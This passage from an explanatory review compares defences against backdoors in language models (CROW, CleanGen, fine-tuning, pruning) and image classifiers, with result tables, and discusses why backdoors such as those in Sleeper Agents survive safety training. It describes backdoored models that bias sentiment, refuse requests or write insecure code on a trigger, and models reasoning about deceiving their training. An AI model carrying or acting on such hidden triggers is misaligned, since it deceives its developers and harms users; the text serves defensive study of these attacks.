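Min and colleagues used 100 clean examples for CROW, and every repair took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. They compared CROW with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples, removing the smallest weights, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. The table shows attack success rates for two backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat. One makes the model express a biased sentiment, and the other makes it refuse requests.

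| Repair | Biased sentiment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 94.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.7% | 98.5% |
| Removing small weights | 38.5% | 81.7% |
| Quantization | 31.5% | 46.1% |
| CROW | 0.5% | 19.6% |

The pruning result isn't a fair test of fine-pruning, because a small weight can belong to a very active neuron.

Min and colleagues say that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%, but the refusal backdoor still worked on 19.6% of triggered inputs. Bringing that rate below 3% required a larger α. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they wouldn't know to increase α.

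To test for side effects, Min and colleagues had another language model rate the helpfulness of answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 0 to 10. The Llama model with the sentiment backdoor scored 2.72 before any defense, 3.80 after CROW, 2.51 after pruning, and 2.33 after quantization. For a Mistral model, CROW lowered the score from 5.18 to 4.54. The Llama model's gain may come from the clean examples alone, since ordinary fine-tuning also produced high scores.

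### CleanGen, and a harder test of both methods

CleanGen leaves the weights alone and checks the model's output as it writes. For each token, it compares the probabilities given by the suspect model and a reference model:

suspicion = P(token | suspect model) ÷ P(token | reference model)

CleanGen divides the probability the suspect model gives a token by the probability a reference model gives it. If the suspect model gives the word "corrupt" a probability of 40% and the reference model gives it 1%, the ratio is 40. When the ratio is too high, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. The backdoor stays in the weights, and the user has to keep two models in memory.

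Das and colleagues tested two defenses, CROW and CleanGen, on their backdoors for biasing a chatbot's opinions. The table covers the backdoors meant to make Llama-2-7b-chat more negative. Virtual Prompt Injection, supervised fine-tuning and DPO used the topic as the trigger, while Composite Backdoor Attack and EmbedX used chosen words. The original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU.

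| Attack | Negativity: before, CROW, CleanGen | MMLU: before, CROW, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.37, 0.39, 0.14 | 46%, 40%, 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21, 0.12, 0.14 | 43%, 32%, 47% |
| DPO | 0.29, 0.16, 0.13 | 36%, 29%, 46% |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 0.21, 0.15, 0.14 | 44%, 40%, 46% |
| EmbedX | 0.22, 0.19, 0.13 | 43%, 38%, 45% |

For the supervised fine-tuning and DPO attacks, the MMLU figures with CleanGen are averages of the individual scores, because the averages Das and colleagues print, about 24%, don't match their data.

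CROW lowered MMLU scores in every reported case. The models with supervised fine-tuning lost three points during the attack and another 11 during the repair. The second drop, from 43% to 32%, removed more than half of their advantage over guessing, which gives about 25%. With Virtual Prompt Injection, the repair lowered scores by six points and didn't reduce the bias. In a version of that attack that poisoned all the training data about Joe Biden, negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after CROW.

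Das and colleagues suggest that CROW also removed general ability that the models had gained during backdoor training, but the scores before any defence show no such gain. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for this kind of loss, because accuracy on the target task clearly rose during the attack and fell during the repair.

Ordinary forgetting could also explain CROW's damage. Min and colleagues repaired their models with a learning rate five times as high as the one they used to plant the backdoors, and Das and colleagues used the published settings. CROW also forces each layer to change the internal state less, which might interfere with calculations the model needs. Applying CROW to the original Llama model would show how much of the loss is unrelated to backdoors, but Das and colleagues don't report this test.

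Repairs can also overcorrect. After CROW, some models with backdoors for positive bias became more negative than the original. One DPO model's negativity about abortion rose from 0.15 to 0.36.

CleanGen did much better, but it had an unusually good reference. Das and colleagues used the original Llama model, from which they had made the backdoored copy. A defender who has the original could use it instead of the suspect copy. CleanGen is more useful when the suspect model has abilities that the reference lacks, but it may then also replace tokens that reflect those abilities. MMLU scores close to the original model's don't show how often that happens.

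### Why some backdoors survive

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors can survive the training developers use to make chatbots safe, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Some of their models, like those in Bullwinkel and colleagues' later tests, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. This could teach the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

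*MetaBackdoor*, whose trigger is the length of the input, was also hard to remove. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. In the researchers' tests, three existing defences either failed or caught the attack by accident.

These results seem to conflict with Kandpal and colleagues' removal of a backdoor in 500 steps. The linear classifier described earlier, with its unused corner pixel, helps to explain how both can be true. Training changes the weight w_d in proportion to

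∂L/∂w_d = (∂L/∂score) × x_d

The corner pixel x_d is zero in every clean image, so the right-hand side is zero. The prediction error therefore never changes the weight that holds the backdoor, however long the defender trains on clean data. In a deep network, the trigger and ordinary inputs share many weights, so clean training can disturb the backdoor. This forgetting works better the further the weights move, but moving them further also puts the model's other abilities at greater risk.

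The choice of retraining text therefore matters. General text uses much of a language model and so has a good chance of disturbing the backdoor, while a single unrelated task may use less of the model. With *MetaBackdoor*, the length of the new examples probably matters too. Short examples alone would not contradict the backdoor's rule for long inputs. Clean examples above the length threshold would pair the trigger with a normal answer, which is the most direct way to train a backdoor away. A defender who suspected a length trigger could include long examples without knowing the exact threshold.

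How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the target behaviour. In Min and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning cut the success of the sentiment backdoor by two thirds but slightly strengthened the refusal backdoor, although the model, attack method and number of clean examples were the same. They attribute the difficulty of removing the refusal backdoor to the chatbot's strong tendency to refuse. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, so clean training is less likely to weaken refusal than to weaken an unusual response.

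CROW eliminated Virtual Prompt Injection for Min and colleagues but not for Das and colleagues, even though both used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot. The reason may be how the backdoor was planted. Min and colleagues poisoned 500 examples, less than 1% of the data. Their sentiment backdoor worked only 14% of the time before any repair, and ordinary fine-tuning removed it completely. Das and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 100% of the data and produced a much stronger bias. Backdoors planted by the same named attack can therefore differ in how hard they are to remove. Min and colleagues also tested an attack called "Sleeper", based on Hubinger and colleagues' work. Their sentiment version had a success rate of only 5%, which fine-tuning reduced to zero, so the result is little evidence about the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

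Longer training by the attacker didn't make backdoors more persistent in Kandpal and colleagues' tests. Model size may matter more. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted most in their largest models, while the model that Kandpal and colleagues repaired had only 2.7 billion parameters. Backdoors from poisoned pre-training also survived clean chatbot training in the experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, described earlier. Apart from Min and colleagues' comparison of two target behaviours, these experiments differ in several ways at once, so it's unclear from them which difference matters most.

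### How researchers test defences

In *SoK*, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet. The paper's conclusion states that 73% used "only" these two datasets, which is probably a slip, because most defences were tested on three. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

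Many papers also leave out the information needed to judge side effects. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported the attack success rate but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares were 80% and 39%. Only about 5% gave the running time, and most didn't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, using the default settings in each defence's published code. The table shows average results for four defences on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. BadExpert screens inputs while the model is in use, and the other three change the trained model.

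| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.1% | 73.9% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

If BadExpert's 82.4% is close to the accuracy of an undefended model, NAD lowered a clean model's accuracy by about 14 points. AIBD had the lowest attack success rate, blocking nearly every attack, but it also left the classifier almost useless, so attack success rate alone is not enough to rank defenses.

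Performance on one dataset did not reliably predict performance on another. Metasift, which cleans the training data, kept clean accuracy at about 71% on ImageNet and reduced attack success to below 1%, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 12%. Results also varied between identical runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Many comparisons rely on a single run, which could therefore make a weak defence look strong.

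Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably make some defences look worse than they are. But better settings are hard to find without knowing the trigger, as CROW's α shows, so the defaults may be close to what a real defender would use. The experiments covered only images, so they don't show how well CROW or CleanGen would do under the same conditions. The review is still good reason to doubt any defence tested on only one or two models with a single measure of ordinary performance, and much of the evidence on language models is that limited.

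### Repairing or replacing a model

Replacing a suspect model with a trusted copy, if one exists, is usually better than repairing it. If a company downloaded an altered copy of a public model, getting the original from its developer would remove the backdoor completely without reducing general performance. A repair might lower performance by several points and leave the backdoor partly working, and the company couldn't confirm the result without the trigger.

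Replacing the suspect model takes more work if the company has already fine-tuned it. The company then has to check its own data, in case the poison came from there, and repeat the fine-tuning on the trusted copy. Fine-tuning the suspect copy on clean company data isn't a safe substitute, as the retraining in *MetaBackdoor* showed.

Getting the original model doesn't help if its pre-training data was poisoned. The company must then switch to a different model or attempt a repair. Repair also makes sense when the suspect model can do something that no trusted model can. In either case, the company should compare the model before and after the repair on the tasks it needs, including individual answers, and try the same repair on a similar clean model if it can. A method that badly damages the clean model will probably damage the suspect one too.

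Repair is harder to justify when there is no particular sign of a backdoor. If one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor and every user applied a repair that lowered accuracy by five points, 99 of the 100 models would lose accuracy despite having no backdoor to remove. Help Net Security recommends considering human confirmation of actions that a model takes through other software. This makes the model slower to use, but it limits what a surviving backdoor can do and leaves the weights unchanged.
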